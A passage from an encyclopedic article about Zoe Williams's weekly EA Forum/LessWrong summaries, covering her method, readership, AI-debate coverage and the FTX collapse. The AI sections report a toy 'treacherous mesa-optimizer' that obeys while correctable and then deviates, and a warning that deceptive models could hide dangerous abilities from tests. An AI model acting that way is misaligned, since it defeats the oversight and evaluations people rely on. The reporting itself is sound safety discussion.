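# Zoe Williams: the weekly EA Forum and LessWrong summaries and her AI governance research

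## Who Zoe Williams is and how the weekly summaries were made

Zoe Williams is the managing director of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which researches the risks of advanced AI and the policies that might reduce them. From August 2022 to May 2023, before she moved into that field, she wrote a digest of the most upvoted posts on two internet forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong. She is not the *Guardian* columnist of the same name.

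She came to both jobs from the technology industry. According to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Zoe Williams*, she earned a degree in statistics and psychology at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and then managed analytics and product teams. During those years, according to IAPS's staff page, *Zoe Williams*, she led research in natural language processing (getting computers to handle ordinary human language) that involved 13 teams on four continents, and modernised the analytics practice of New Zealand's largest online marketplace.

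By August 2022 she was working at Rethink Priorities (RP), a research organisation founded in 2018 that looks for neglected ways to do good. RP's *About us* lists animal welfare, global health, catastrophic risks and AI among its subjects. Williams was executive research assistant to Peter Wildeford, one of the two co-founders named in RP's *Our Team*. She also organised the effective altruism group in Christchurch, according to the author's note in *EA & LW Forum Weekly Summaries*, Reletter's directory entry for the email edition of her digest.

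Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and the EA Forum is its main online forum. A week's posts there might include a cost estimate for a malaria charity, an argument about population ethics, a job advertisement and a debate about how the movement is run. LessWrong is a forum on reasoning and the risks from AI. Researchers post and debate much of the work on AI alignment there, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Many authors publish the same post on both sites. Readers vote posts up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Posts with little karma soon drop off the front page.

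### The method of the first issue

Williams published the first issue on 30 August 2022, covering the week of 21 to 27 August. She started the series because people were writing more and more on both forums, and nobody could easily keep up. She was already summarising Wildeford's weekly reading for him at his request, and with RP's support she turned this into a public series.

She explained her procedure at the top of the issue. On Sunday she searched each forum separately for every post from the past week with more than 40 karma. She read or skimmed each one, then summarised those that seemed relevant to Wildeford. If a post went up late in the week and had not reached 40 by Sunday, she might pick it up the following week. She left out technical AI posts because she did not think she had the background to do them justice.

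Posts that passed the first test but failed the second were listed by title under the heading "Didn't Summarize". She asked authors not to treat being listed there as a judgement of quality. A post could be listed because its subject was outside Wildeford's work, because its title was informative enough by itself, or because she had covered it under the other forum. The first list included an account of translating a book on existential risk into Czech and a paper on treating seasonal depression with very bright light. The list made it easy to check her choices among posts with enough karma, but a post with 35 karma appeared in neither the summaries nor the list, however good it was.

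The issue ended with a section on Twitter. Williams skimmed five lists of accounts, on AI, effective altruism, forecasting, national security (mostly nuclear) and science (mostly biosecurity), and shared what she thought forum readers would want. The first batch included an £800 million British research agency, a new covid booster in the United States and the public release of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

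Williams told readers how closely she had read things. One of the longer entries in the first issue covered a health economist's review of the model that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses to estimate what its recommended charities achieve. Williams warned that she had only skimmed the review and might have missed parts, but she still described a specific inconsistency the economist had found. GiveWell assumed that when the Malaria Consortium prevented one malaria death, it indirectly prevented another half a death. GiveWell had not applied the same logic to the Against Malaria Foundation, and so undercounted that charity's relative impact. Williams added that the review was favourable overall and that someone from GiveWell had already asked for details in the comments. The review later won one of the top prizes in a contest for criticism of effective altruism that drew 341 entries.

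Williams expected to make mistakes with so many posts to summarize, and she asked authors to comment or message her privately if she had misrepresented them. The first correction came quickly, on her entry for a book-length climate change report written as part of the research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The report judged climate change by its effect on the very long-term future. Williams first wrote that the author considered it one of the most important problems from that point of view, and in the same sentence that he advised people to focus on other risks. A reader found this confusing and asked whether a "not" was missing.

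Before she replied, she went back to the report's conclusion and rewrote the sentence instead of just adding the word. The reader had noticed a slip of grammar, but the original summary had also blurred the report's main finding. In the new sentence, the author concluded that climate change was still important, but less so than some other global catastrophic risks, such as biological ones. His reason was now that those risks were both larger and more neglected, while in the first version it had been only that they were more neglected.

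Another reader pointed out that her entry on a round of animal welfare grants contained no information beyond the title. Williams agreed. She had decided partway through not to summarise that post and had forgotten to move it to the other list.

Later she began asking for corrections before publication. Williams's Forum profile, *Zoe Williams*, includes several draft summaries she posted as comments under the original posts, each inviting edits and noting that the text would appear in that week's issue. One explained how Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had set a new bar for its grants on long-term risks, and said that about 55% of such grants from the previous 18 months would have cleared it. This was a better check than the one she started with, because it put the summary in front of the author and people who had just read the post, who were the most likely to notice a mistake.

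### Changes of format

Readers suggested several of the early changes. One commented on the first issue to ask for authors' names, to save a click, and Williams promised to include them the following week. Another wanted a podcast read by a human. Williams replied that she had no time to make one but anyone was welcome to try, and within three weeks Coleman Snell had taken it on.

Snell's recordings went out on an existing volunteer feed. According to Peter Hartree's *Announcing EA Forum Podcast* (2022), Garrett Baker and David Reinstein had started it in July 2021 to narrate forum posts and had published their latest narration in January 2022. The feed carried the weekly summaries from September, and by late November they were available under their own name, "EA Forum (Summaries)".

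The issue for 12 to 18 September, which announced the podcast, also opened with a short curated section for people who didn't have time to read everything. Its entries appeared again under their topics, so a reader could read only that section, or skip it and miss nothing.

When Williams missed a week, she covered two weeks in the next issue and raised the karma threshold for including a post. After Covid delayed her, the issue for 26 September to 9 October included only posts above 80 karma, twice the usual threshold. In February 2023, after a holiday, she set the threshold for a two-week issue at 130. This kept the issues to a readable length, but a post's chance of being included depended partly on the week it was published.

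The largest redesign came in January. In *EA & LW Forum Summaries (9th Jan to 15th Jan 23′)* (2023), Williams merged the two forums into one sequence arranged by topic, because so many posts appeared on both. She also raised the karma requirement for the main section and said it would keep rising, since typical scores were going up and a fixed bar would have let in more posts each month. To balance this, she added "special mentions" for a handful of posts that fell short of the bar but that she considered important or undervalued. The first selection included a survey of methods for detecting new pathogens early, a report on a trial that introduced 44 newcomers to members of the movement, and a free store of almost 300 internet domains for new projects.

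Special mentions let her add posts to the summaries, whereas the original rules only let her remove posts from a list that voters had drawn up. The January issue had neither the curated opening nor the Twitter section, and issues were generally shorter from then on. The EA Forum estimates reading times of 11 to 20 minutes for the issues she posted in 2022 and 6 to 14 minutes for those from 2023.

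### Readers and votes

Williams produced 30 issues in 37 weeks. Twenty-five covered one week, three covered two weeks, and two covered three weeks. The EA Forum's page for the series, *Weekly Summaries (project)* (2022), lists every issue except the one for 31 October to 6 November, with the votes and comments each had received by April 2026.

The first issue did far better than any other, with 144 points and 14 comments. Commenters called it great and extremely helpful, and one joked that because it had more than 40 upvotes, the next issue would have to include it. The second issue got 42 points. The median score across the 29 listed issues is 26, and 18 of them got no comments. The redesigned January issue scored lowest, with 14 points, and the next two got 15 and 16. Scores recovered somewhat in the spring, with a high of 44 for the last week of April.

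A first instalment collects votes for the idea as well as for its contents, and readers don't need to vote for the same idea every week. The drop in votes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people lost interest, though perhaps some did. The votes also leave out a good part of the audience, since people who read the summaries by email or listened to Snell had no reason to open the forum and vote. LessWrong readers voted separately on a cross-posted copy, where the January issue got 17 points.

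The summaries were also hard to find. When the series stopped, one commenter wrote that they had found the summaries really helpful but had almost never come across them, because the posts seldom got enough upvotes to stay on the main page for long. If that was common, low scores partly caused the low readership. The commenter thought the forum should have built the summaries into the site.

The size of the audience is unknown. The votes show only that the series had a small and fairly steady following among people who used the forum itself. Reletter counts 34 mailings of the email edition but shows the number of subscribers only to paying customers. The closest public figure for the podcast is older than the series. David Reinstein, in a comment under *Reading the EA Forum; audio content* (2021), said the episodes he had recorded for the volunteer feed got about 15 to 20 listens each. That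 was in the feed's first days, so it is a poor guide to how many people listened to Snell more than a year later. In April 2023 Williams surveyed readers and, separately, podcast listeners. The next month she thanked the respondents and called their answers great input, but she didn't give any results.

### The hiatus, and what took the place of the series

On 17 May 2023 Williams announced that the summaries would pause. She had taken a new job at RP as a research manager in AI governance and strategy. RP planned to use the break to rethink the format and hire someone else to run the project, which she expected to take four to six months. She asked people to stay subscribed because the successor would use the same email list and podcast channel. The notice got 51 points, more than any issue except the first.

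The series never resumed. The last mailing Reletter lists is the hiatus notice, and in April 2026 the EA Forum's page for the project showed no later issue by Williams or a successor at RP.

Her notice pointed readers to several alternatives, and two of them show what the summaries had added. One was the EA Forum Digest, a weekly email from the forum's staff. In *Forum Digest*, Lizka (2022) explained that the staff chose their favourite posts of the week and neither aimed for high karma nor required it. The Digest therefore relied more on human judgement than Williams's series did. But it offered mainly links, so subscribers still had to read the posts themselves. *Digest 175 short*, a shortened issue that Toby sent out for the forum team, consists of recommended posts, announcements and one "classic" post with its reading time.

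The other was the Nonlinear Library, which went to the opposite extreme and used text-to-speech software to turn whole posts from the EA Forum, LessWrong and other blogs into audio, as its founders explained in *Listen to more EA content with The Nonlinear Library*. It included any post above a fairly low karma threshold and did not help listeners decide which posts were worth their time. Williams's entries fell between the two, usually giving the author's main claim and the chief reasons for it in a paragraph or a few bullet points. That would have been enough for many readers to decide whether to open the post, and some would have read only the summary.

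Three months into the hiatus, a forum user, Hamish McDoodles, tried to fill the gap with automated summaries. In a day he put together scripts that collected every post of the past week with more than 50 karma from both forums, had OpenAI's GPT-4 summarise each one, and formatted the results as a forum post. He guessed that the whole thing had cost about $5. The post appeared on 23 August 2023 and earned 59 points. One commenter wrote that they very much missed the weekly summaries.

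McDoodles said he had not checked the summaries carefully. He had seen no outright fabrication, but they often dropped useful details or put the emphasis in the wrong place. He had also cut pieces out of the middle of posts that were too long for the model. Readers noticed that the scripts garbled some usernames and left out co-authors.

He also hoped to include the top comments, which he expected to be hard. Williams had added important comments by hand. In October 2022 she summarised a post about a Swiss vote on abolishing factory farming, which failed with 37% in favour. She included a comment from Jonas Vollmer, who had helped launch the initiative, that in Switzerland a result between 30% and 50% usually counts as symbolic support and not as a complete failure. McDoodles and his commenters discussed a next issue, but the project's page lists only the first.

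The forum's staff automated the job differently. Their SummaryBot account posts AI-generated summaries as comments, each with a short executive summary, a list of key points and a request that readers reply if they spot an error. These summaries are often longer than Williams's were. When the staff tried a newer model, they announced in *SummaryBot v2 beta* that it would run "with less human oversight". The bot comments under each post separately, so it helps readers who have already opened the page, whereas Williams's readers needed to find out which of the week's posts to open.

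SummaryBot is still running. It commented on *EA Organization Updates January 2026* (2026) and was still adding summaries in June 2026. The Nonlinear Library announced on 26 September 2024 that it would publish no new episodes, because both forums now had official audio channels and its own work no longer made a difference. The EA Forum's channel had put out 59 episodes in 2026 by May, all narrations of full posts, according to Play Podcasts' *EA Forum Podcast (Curated & popular)*. It is unclear whether the Digest still goes out in 2026, though its numbering reached at least 175. None of these services offers a weekly selection of posts from both forums, read and summarised by a person, as Williams did.

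## How the summaries reported debates about AI

Williams skipped technical AI posts in the first issue, so its AI coverage was mostly strategy and forecasts. She summarised OpenAI's published plan for aligning its models and a list of 26 research projects that the alignment researcher Richard Ngo wanted to see. She listed technical posts such as "Finding Goals in the World Model" under "Didn't Summarize".

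By November 2022 she was describing experiments, including a toy model by a LessWrong user, MadHatter, who wanted to show that a "treacherous mesa-optimizer" was possible. Such a system ends up with a different goal from the one its trainers intended, but behaves as they want while they can still correct it. MadHatter's program was meant to follow the line X = Y on a graph, but MadHatter gave it a different goal and built in the information that humans could not control it past Y = 5. After that point it sometimes left the line. Because MadHatter had put in the conditions for treachery by hand, the experiment showed only that the behaviour could happen, not that ordinary training leads to it.

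The next issue had several entries on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. Williams reported on a hackathon where about 70 people submitted 25 projects. One winning project compared what a Connect Four program had learned with the game's known best solution.

She still passed over some technical posts, and for the most mathematical ones she often reprinted the author's summary. This avoided mistakes, but a newcomer would have struggled with some of those entries. In March 2023 she published *AI Safety*, an overview of seven months of forum discussion. She warned that its technical half was thinner than its governance half because she had no technical background in AI, and she asked readers to help fill it in.

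The podcast covered less of the debate about AI because it left out the LessWrong posts. When someone asked why in October 2022, Williams explained that episodes were meant to last about 20 minutes and that LessWrong posts tended to be too technical to follow by ear. For the 7 to 13 November issue, this meant omitting Nate Soares's argument that the existing alignment proposals would all fail and Eric Drexler's argument that several superintelligent systems need not collude against humans.

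### Automating the research, or buying time for it

The first issue summarized a post by Ian McKenzie that collected researchers' views on whether AI could do alignment research itself. The post distinguished between AI that assists humans, which already existed; AI that makes original contributions, which arguably existed "a little"; and AI that builds its own aligned successor, which did not exist.

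Soares thought an AI able to help would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, so building one was no easier than building an aligned AI. John Wentworth was happy for AI to assist as autocomplete does, but he didn't think people could hand over the hard parts. Evan Hubinger was more hopeful because of GPT-3, which could imitate the process behind its training data without goal-directed behaviour. A model like that might safely write new alignment research if its developers could keep it from developing goals. Ethan Perez was unsure whether any of this would be easier than doing the work by hand, but wanted to build tools that could later run on more powerful AI. Ngo considered AI help essential in the long run, but for the time being he wanted people to do ordinary research so that they would know what to automate.

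Much of this debate depends on whether an AI can be good enough at research to help without also being dangerous. Soares thought it couldn't, and Hubinger thought imitation might be a way to get that ability without the danger. Williams warned that she was giving "summarized views of summarized views", which might not represent the experts well.

In November a forum user called AW argued that many alignment researchers should stop doing technical work and try to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually). AW reasoned that a one-year delay would give every alignment researcher an extra year. AW suggested talking to researchers at the leading labs, testing the counterarguments common there, supporting the labs' safety teams and promoting standards on things like information security. AW wanted 40 to 60% of alignment researchers and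 20 to 40% of the people who recruit for the field to do this. AW also thought time gained shortly before AGI would be worth most because researchers would have better tools by then.

Williams listed objections to slowing down AI in her March overview. Outreach might draw more attention to AI in general, the most cautious developers might fall behind, and safety research might itself need more capable models. Leopold Aschenbrenner's post, which she summarised in *Summaries of top forum posts 27th March to 16th April*, argued for the opposite approach to AW's. He counted about 300 technical alignment researchers against 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, and called for a research effort on the scale of the first moon landing. On his count, AW's plan would have moved between 120 and 180 of the roughly 300 alignment researchers out of the field.

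### When transformative AI would arrive

Forum writers often used the term "transformative AI" for AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In a well-known report, Ajeya Cotra had estimated when it would arrive based on the computing power needed to train it, which she estimated using biological comparisons such as the human brain and the whole of evolution. Marius Hobbhahn changed some of her assumptions in a post that Williams covered in November 2022. He thought training would need less computing power than Cotra had assumed, because humans learn inefficiently. He also assumed faster progress in algorithms and gave less weight to the comparison with evolution. His median estimate for when enough computing power would be available was 2036. Williams included his caveat that this was not an estimate of when AI could become dangerous.

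Basil Halperin, J. Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI soon, in a post that Williams summarised in *EA & LW Forum Summaries (9th Jan to 15th Jan 23′)*. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up interest rates. Real interest rates (rates after inflation) should therefore have been high if investors expected transformative AI soon, but they weren't. Either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, anyone could profit by betting that rates would rise, and philanthropists should borrow while rates were low.

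Three months later, *Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)* included a reply from a forum user, Jakob. He argued that well-informed investors had no reason to make that bet, because it would tie up their money until they were dead or so rich that the winnings didn't matter. They might spend more and save less, but there were too few of them to affect interest rates. He thought rates worked more like a poll of upper-middle-class savers, who might even save more if they worried about losing their jobs to AI.

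Jakob's point is a serious problem for the original argument, which depends on somebody profiting from correcting the market. It shows that interest rates were poor evidence about whether transformative AI was close, not that it was close. Someone who read only the January issue would have seen the argument but not the reply, which is a drawback of reporting a debate week by week.

### The issues after ChatGPT and GPT-4

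OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the release hardly changed that week's issue. The curated section at the top had a survey about the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, LessWrong's annual review of its best posts, and an argument against using neuron counts to compare the moral importance of animals. Further down, two of the nine AI entries from LessWrong were about ChatGPT, and both described its failures. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the tricks people had used on the first day to get past its safeguards, including requests for hate speech and for instructions on enriching uranium. Another user, ThomasW, got a reply from ChatGPT that orange juice could replace tequila in a drink because both were sweet. It then wrote that tequila wasn't sweet, and that a "relatively high sugar content" didn't mean tequila contained sugar.

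When someone asked that week how she produced the summaries, Williams replied that she still did everything manually, but that ChatGPT's summaries were "pretty decent" and she was looking into which kinds of posts it handled well.

In the following months, the summaries covered companies and money more. Williams opened the AI section of *EA and LW Forum Weekly Summary 30th Jan 5th Feb 2023* (2023) with Google's $300 million investment in Anthropic. Google got a stake of about 10%, and Anthropic had to spend the money on Google's computing services.

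By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, much of the discussion was about how companies test models and decide whether to release them. In *EA and LW Forum Weekly Summary 13th 19th March 2023* (2023), Williams listed the release first in the AI section and pointed readers to OpenAI's 60-page account of the safety problems. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 for power-seeking behaviour. OpenAI had also asked forecasters whether a delayed release or quieter publicity would reduce racing between companies.

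In other entries in the issue, Hubinger and Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, questioned whether this was enough. Hubinger was pleased that people were testing models for dangerous abilities, but pointed out that a deceptive model could hide them. He also wanted tests of how well developers understood their own models. Arnold doubted that AI companies were organised well enough to stop when they needed to. He cited a hospital group that had taken eight years to cut its accidents drastically, and argued that AI companies should start now in case they needed as long.

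The issue also reported that Matthew Barnett had conceded a bet early. The year before, he had bet against the idea that dangerous AI capabilities were only three to seven years away, but he now expected to lose.

Some of the difference between the two issues came from the January redesign, which grouped AI posts from both forums near the top. Layout is a less likely explanation for the shift in subject, because Williams could only summarise what people had posted and voted for.

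### Whether to pause

The debate about buying time reached the newspapers two weeks after GPT-4's release, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI labs in an open letter to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people had signed it by the time Williams summarised it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In the same entry, she reported Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection in *Time* that the proposal was too modest, because six months was not long enough to solve the safety problem.

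Others thought a pause might do harm. Steven Byrnes suggested that if large language models were going to stall before they became transformative, a ban on giant training runs would give researchers more time to work on new algorithms, which might be the real danger. Kelsey Piper wanted AI development to slow down, but in "The costs of caution" she set out what she considered a strong objection. Advanced AI could speed up medical and economic progress that saves lives, so some people would die because of a delay.

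Yudkowsky and Piper both wanted AI to go more slowly, but they were weighing different things. If AI would probably kill everyone, the lives lost to a delay would be few by comparison. Those lives matter much more to someone who thinks the risk is low or doubts that a pause would reduce it, such as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. In a Twitter exchange that Williams summarised in late April, he rejected the idea that matching an AI's objectives to human values was particularly difficult and told Yudkowsky to stop scaremongering.

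### Public opinion and government policy

The entry on the letter appeared alongside one on a YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults. Of those polled, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and 69% supported a six-month pause, with no meaningful differences by region, gender or political party.

The second figure needs some care because YouGov first told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. Williams had covered polling that showed how much the setup of a question matters. About 40% of Americans had agreed with a ban on slaughterhouses in earlier polls, but support was 15.7% when Rethink Priorities showed people arguments for and against and asked them to explain their reasoning. Support for a pause might have fallen less under similar conditions, but the YouGov figure can't show that.

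Her coverage of government policy was mostly brief and practical. For Spain, she used Guillem Bas, Jaime Sevilla and Mónica Ulloa's own summary of their proposals. The European Union was preparing its AI law, and Spain was going to test enforcement in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial lasting about three years. The three authors wanted the trial to include outside audits, evaluations of the most advanced models, deliberate attempts to make systems fail, and a database of incidents.

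On 11 April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Some people in AI safety hoped this meant China was taking AI risk seriously and might join a treaty. Lao Mein, a LessWrong user, called the draft a PR statement that nobody in China was talking about, and thought any real concern behind it was about near-term stability. Williams reported this as Lao Mein's argument. It was one person's impression, and she had no opposing post to summarize alongside it.

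Her last issue covered the measures the White House announced on 4 May. The government would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, bringing the total to 25, and would draft guidelines for how its own agencies used AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to a public evaluation of their systems at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

### Two summaries beside their originals

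In late April 2023 Williams summarised a post in which Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, estimated the chances of various disasters. She reported his estimate of a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. This included 22% for an AI takeover, 9% for extinction in other ways connected with AI, and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia.

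Those numbers are right, but *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows that Christiano gave others too. He split the 22% chance of AI takeover into 15% for AI built by humans and 7% for a later generation built by AI. He also put the chance that most humans die at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes such as war. He therefore thought that most people would survive in about half of the takeover scenarios.

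Without those figures, a reader could easily add 22% and 9% and conclude that Christiano saw a 31% chance of extinction. His figure for most people dying was 20%, which includes outcomes with survivors. The omission also made him look more pessimistic than before. Six weeks earlier, Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) had listed him at 10 to 20% in a comparison of views on human extinction. The 46% covered much more than extinction. Williams also left out Christiano's warning that his numbers were very rough and changed from day to day, so he came across as more certain than he was.

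The following week she summarised Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Ngo thought it was becoming less useful to ask whether a system was AGI, and proposed a scale instead. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. A one-second AGI would need to beat experts at tasks like recognising objects, and a one-month AGI at tasks like supervising a large project.

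Williams kept Ngo's definition almost word for word and gave examples from both ends of his scale, which let readers understand it. But she said only that he made some predictions for 2025, so readers of the summary couldn't check whether he turned out to be right. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo predicted that the best humans would still be better than AI, though much slower, at writing novels, carrying out a plan over several days and making scientific breakthroughs. He mostly expected these predictions to come true in about two years, but allowed 2.75 because others might judge them more strictly.

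METR, which evaluates AI models, now measures something similar. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR uses mostly software tasks, whereas Ngo's scale requires a system to beat most experts at most kinds of intellectual work.

In both cases Williams got the main idea right but lost detail that affected how much weight a reader should give it. Two entries are too few to judge the series, but they suggest that her summaries were better for learning what someone had argued than as a source for their numbers.

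### What karma can show about opinion

The collection page, *Weekly Forum Summaries*, recommends the series for getting "a quick sense of ongoing discussions and topics". Karma is good enough for that, since it shows what forum users noticed and wanted others to read, but it is a poor guide to what AI researchers believe.

People vote for posts they disagree with, and for posts that don't argue anything. In the scores for 14 March 2023, listed on the same page as *AI Safety*, a link to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 got 151 points on LessWrong. A post by Jeffrey Ladish on how to work out the difficulty of alignment got 12, far too few for the main section of an issue. The gap shows that GPT-4 was big news, but it isn't evidence of whether Ladish was right.

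Karma also favours new arguments. In her overview, Williams noted that few popular posts in the previous seven months had made new arguments for a high risk from AI, while posts arguing against it had appeared steadily. The main arguments for high risk were older, so their supporters had less reason to repeat them. Anyone who counted posts on each side could have concluded that the forums were losing interest in a view that many of their users still held.

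Finally, forum voters are not a representative sample of AI researchers. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander cited a survey that put the median machine learning researcher's estimate at 5 to 10%, and gave the average among people working on alignment as about 30%. Surveys also have problems, and only 107 of 229 people with knowledge of AI governance replied to one that Williams reported in the GPT-4 issue. But readers could at least see how many people hadn't answered, which a karma score doesn't show.

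## How the summaries handled the FTX collapse and community disputes

The biggest story Williams covered was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's richest supporters. He and FTX financed the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and quickly became a major source of money for the movement, including for AI safety. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried a month later, and in November 2023 a New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An appeals court heard his appeal in November 2025.

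The bankruptcy meant that people waiting for Future Fund grants were unlikely to get them, and some who had already been paid worried they would have to return the money. Open Philanthropy said it would keep funding work on long-term risks, but it paused most new commitments while it decided how much to raise its standards. Vael Gates, who had interviewed 97 AI researchers about the dangers of advanced AI, was winding the project down by February 2023 because its Future Fund money was running out.

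### The two November issues

Williams posted her first issue on the collapse on 16 November and put FTX at the top. She explained that Binance, a rival exchange, had sold its holdings of FTX's own coin. The coin's price fell, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them. She also reported claims, unproven at the time, that Bankman-Fried had misused customers' funds to prop up his trading company, Alameda Research.

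Williams told readers where they could find someone to talk to. She then explained that anyone who had received grant money after 11 August might have to return it because of the bankruptcy, and that two small programmes were offering emergency funding. She later added that Open Philanthropy was taking applications from affected grantees.

Below this she listed 32 posts by title and author, newest first. The earliest were about the news that FTX had probably collapsed, followed by the resignation of the Future Fund's staff and several condemnations of fraud. People then discussed whether grantees should return their money, and in the newest posts they argued about how to reform the movement.

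But the titles gave little idea of what anyone had argued. Williams gave a few of the main points in her introduction. She named some of the people who had condemned any misuse of customers' money, but didn't say who had proposed the ideas for preventing another collapse. Under philosophy, she also summarised a post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. Chappell argued that sensible utilitarians don't violate people's rights whenever the immediate consequences look good, because such calculations are unreliable. His argument was directly relevant to whether Bankman-Fried's ethics had encouraged the fraud, but Williams didn't mention FTX in the entry.

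Williams was travelling the following week, so the next issue came out on 29 November and covered two weeks. She raised the karma threshold to 70 and moved the FTX posts to the end, where she sorted 43 posts into eight groups, including media coverage, resources, statements, proposals and whether the movement could have prevented the collapse.

Grouping the posts made it much easier to find things and to see where people disagreed. In the proposals group, Rob Bensinger wanted people to "blurt out" objections whenever something seemed false, because he thought this would catch both honest mistakes and bad actors. In the next group, a user called D0TheMath wanted people to establish what had happened before they proposed solutions. Williams also grouped two posts explaining that organisations were saying so little mainly because of legal advice.

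The grouping worked less well for the question of prevention. Williams covered five posts in one sentence, saying that they discussed whether the movement was to blame, whether anyone could have noticed the problems earlier, and whether effective altruism had motivated Bankman-Fried. She did not say how any of the posts answered these questions.

The new arrangement also no longer showed the order of events. Half of the 32 posts from the first issue appeared again, but none of the 13 oldest did, so the Future Fund resignations and the earliest condemnations were missing. The curated section at the top had nothing about the collapse itself, which suited people who were tired of the subject. It covered the first American safety approval for lab-grown meat, a review of whether insects feel pain, and an AI essay contest that Open Philanthropy was planning, which could take adapted entries from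 an earlier Future Fund competition. Another post in the issue, "Stop Thinking about FTX. Think About Getting Zika Instead", sought volunteers for a study in which researchers deliberately infect people with the Zika virus.

On the EA Forum, the first of these issues got 38 points, the fourth-highest score in the series, and the second got 22. Nobody commented on either.

In February, Williams covered a more personal account of Bankman-Fried by Nate Soares in *EA and LW Forum Weekly Summary 6th 19th Feb 2023* (2023). Soares had written it in November but held it back because much of it was second-hand and people had told him things in confidence. A friend had warned him about Bankman-Fried. Soares weighed the warning against signs that Bankman-Fried meant well, and ended up unsure whether he was a force for good. He later realised that Bankman-Fried might have had altruistic aims and still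 be untrustworthy in how he pursued them. Williams reprinted most of Soares's summary, which explained the mistake better than her brief November entries could have.

### Rethink Priorities as employer and subject

RP was paying for the series while dealing with the effects of the collapse. In the 29 November issue, Williams gave three paragraphs to RP's review of its year and its plans for 2023. She reported that RP had worked on about 60 research projects, that it needed new donors now that the Future Fund had closed, and that its most urgent need was unrestricted donations.

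This was a fundraising appeal in a publication that RP supported, but Williams passed on other organisations' appeals in much the same way. In December she told readers that the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, which runs a hotel for people studying or working on charitable projects, welcomed donations, and she reported how many months of funding it had left.

The summaries listed RP's statement on FTX, which Wildeford signed with two colleagues, by title only. They did the same with statements by William MacAskill and by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, so RP got no special treatment there.

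Williams's handling of the post that called for an independent investigation is harder to judge. Tyrone-Jay Barugh, who wrote it, wanted RP, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, which runs the EA Forum and the movement's main conferences) to hire someone to find out whether leading figures had known about the likely fraud. Williams listed the post in both November issues. In the second, she wrote a sentence or so about each of the other four proposals but nothing about this one.

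The most likely reason is that Barugh's very long title already gave the whole proposal, and Williams had said from the start that she might skip a post with an informative title. But the title referred to RP only by its initials, and Williams didn't mention that RP was her employer. The top of the issue carried a general disclosure, "Supported by Rethink Priorities", but a newcomer might not have connected it with the initials.

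The same problem came up in December, when she summarised a post by someone who approved less of the movement after the collapse. The author thought worse of CEA and MacAskill, but better of several others, including RP and Peter Wildeford. Williams was Wildeford's assistant, and a brief disclosure would have let readers take that into account.

Her selections don't suggest much favouritism towards RP. Two of the nine curated picks in three issues from late November and December came from RP projects, both in the same week. RP also got two of the 20 special mentions in five issues from January and February. That share isn't surprising for an organisation that published so much on the forum.

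### Two accusations in January

In January 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose writing had helped draw attention to the risks of AI, apologised for a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in the 1990s. In *EA & LW Forum Summaries (9th Jan to 15th Jan 23′)*, Williams listed the forum's discussion thread under "Didn't Summarize" and noted only that it was an open thread, so readers who hadn't heard about the email couldn't tell what Bostrom had apologised for.

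The same issue had several entries about how the movement should deal with controversy. One author argued that people overestimate the downsides of speaking up and should usually do it anyway. Another wrote about how to respect people without being devastated when they disappoint you. Williams explained these arguments clearly, but readers who relied on the issue wouldn't have known about the dispute that dominated the forum that week.

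She also listed, without a summary, a post reporting an allegation that the Future of Life Institute had offered funding to a far-right foundation. A week later, in *EA and LW Forum Weekly Summary 16th 22nd Jan 23* (2023), she summarised the reply from Max Tegmark, the institute's president. He said the institute had given the foundation no money, would give it none in future, and had rejected its application in November after checking its background.

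This was unfair to the accusers, because Williams explained the defence but not the charge. They had accused the institute of *offering* money, so saying that it never paid any isn't a full answer. Before turning down the application, the institute had sent a letter offering $100,000 to the foundation, which was connected to a Swedish far-right newspaper. Readers of the two issues would have seen the headline of an accusation followed by what looked like a complete denial.

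Williams did cover other criticism. In the same issue as Tegmark's reply, one of her longest entries summarised "Doing EA Better", which ten people had written under the name ConcernedEAs. They argued that the movement was too hierarchical and closed to outside ideas, and that some of its beliefs suited its donors suspiciously well. They wanted more democratic control of funding and less power for the movement's leaders. She also summarised Nick Whitaker's reply that the money belonged to the donors and that demanding control of it might drive them away.

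### Wytham Abbey and the front page

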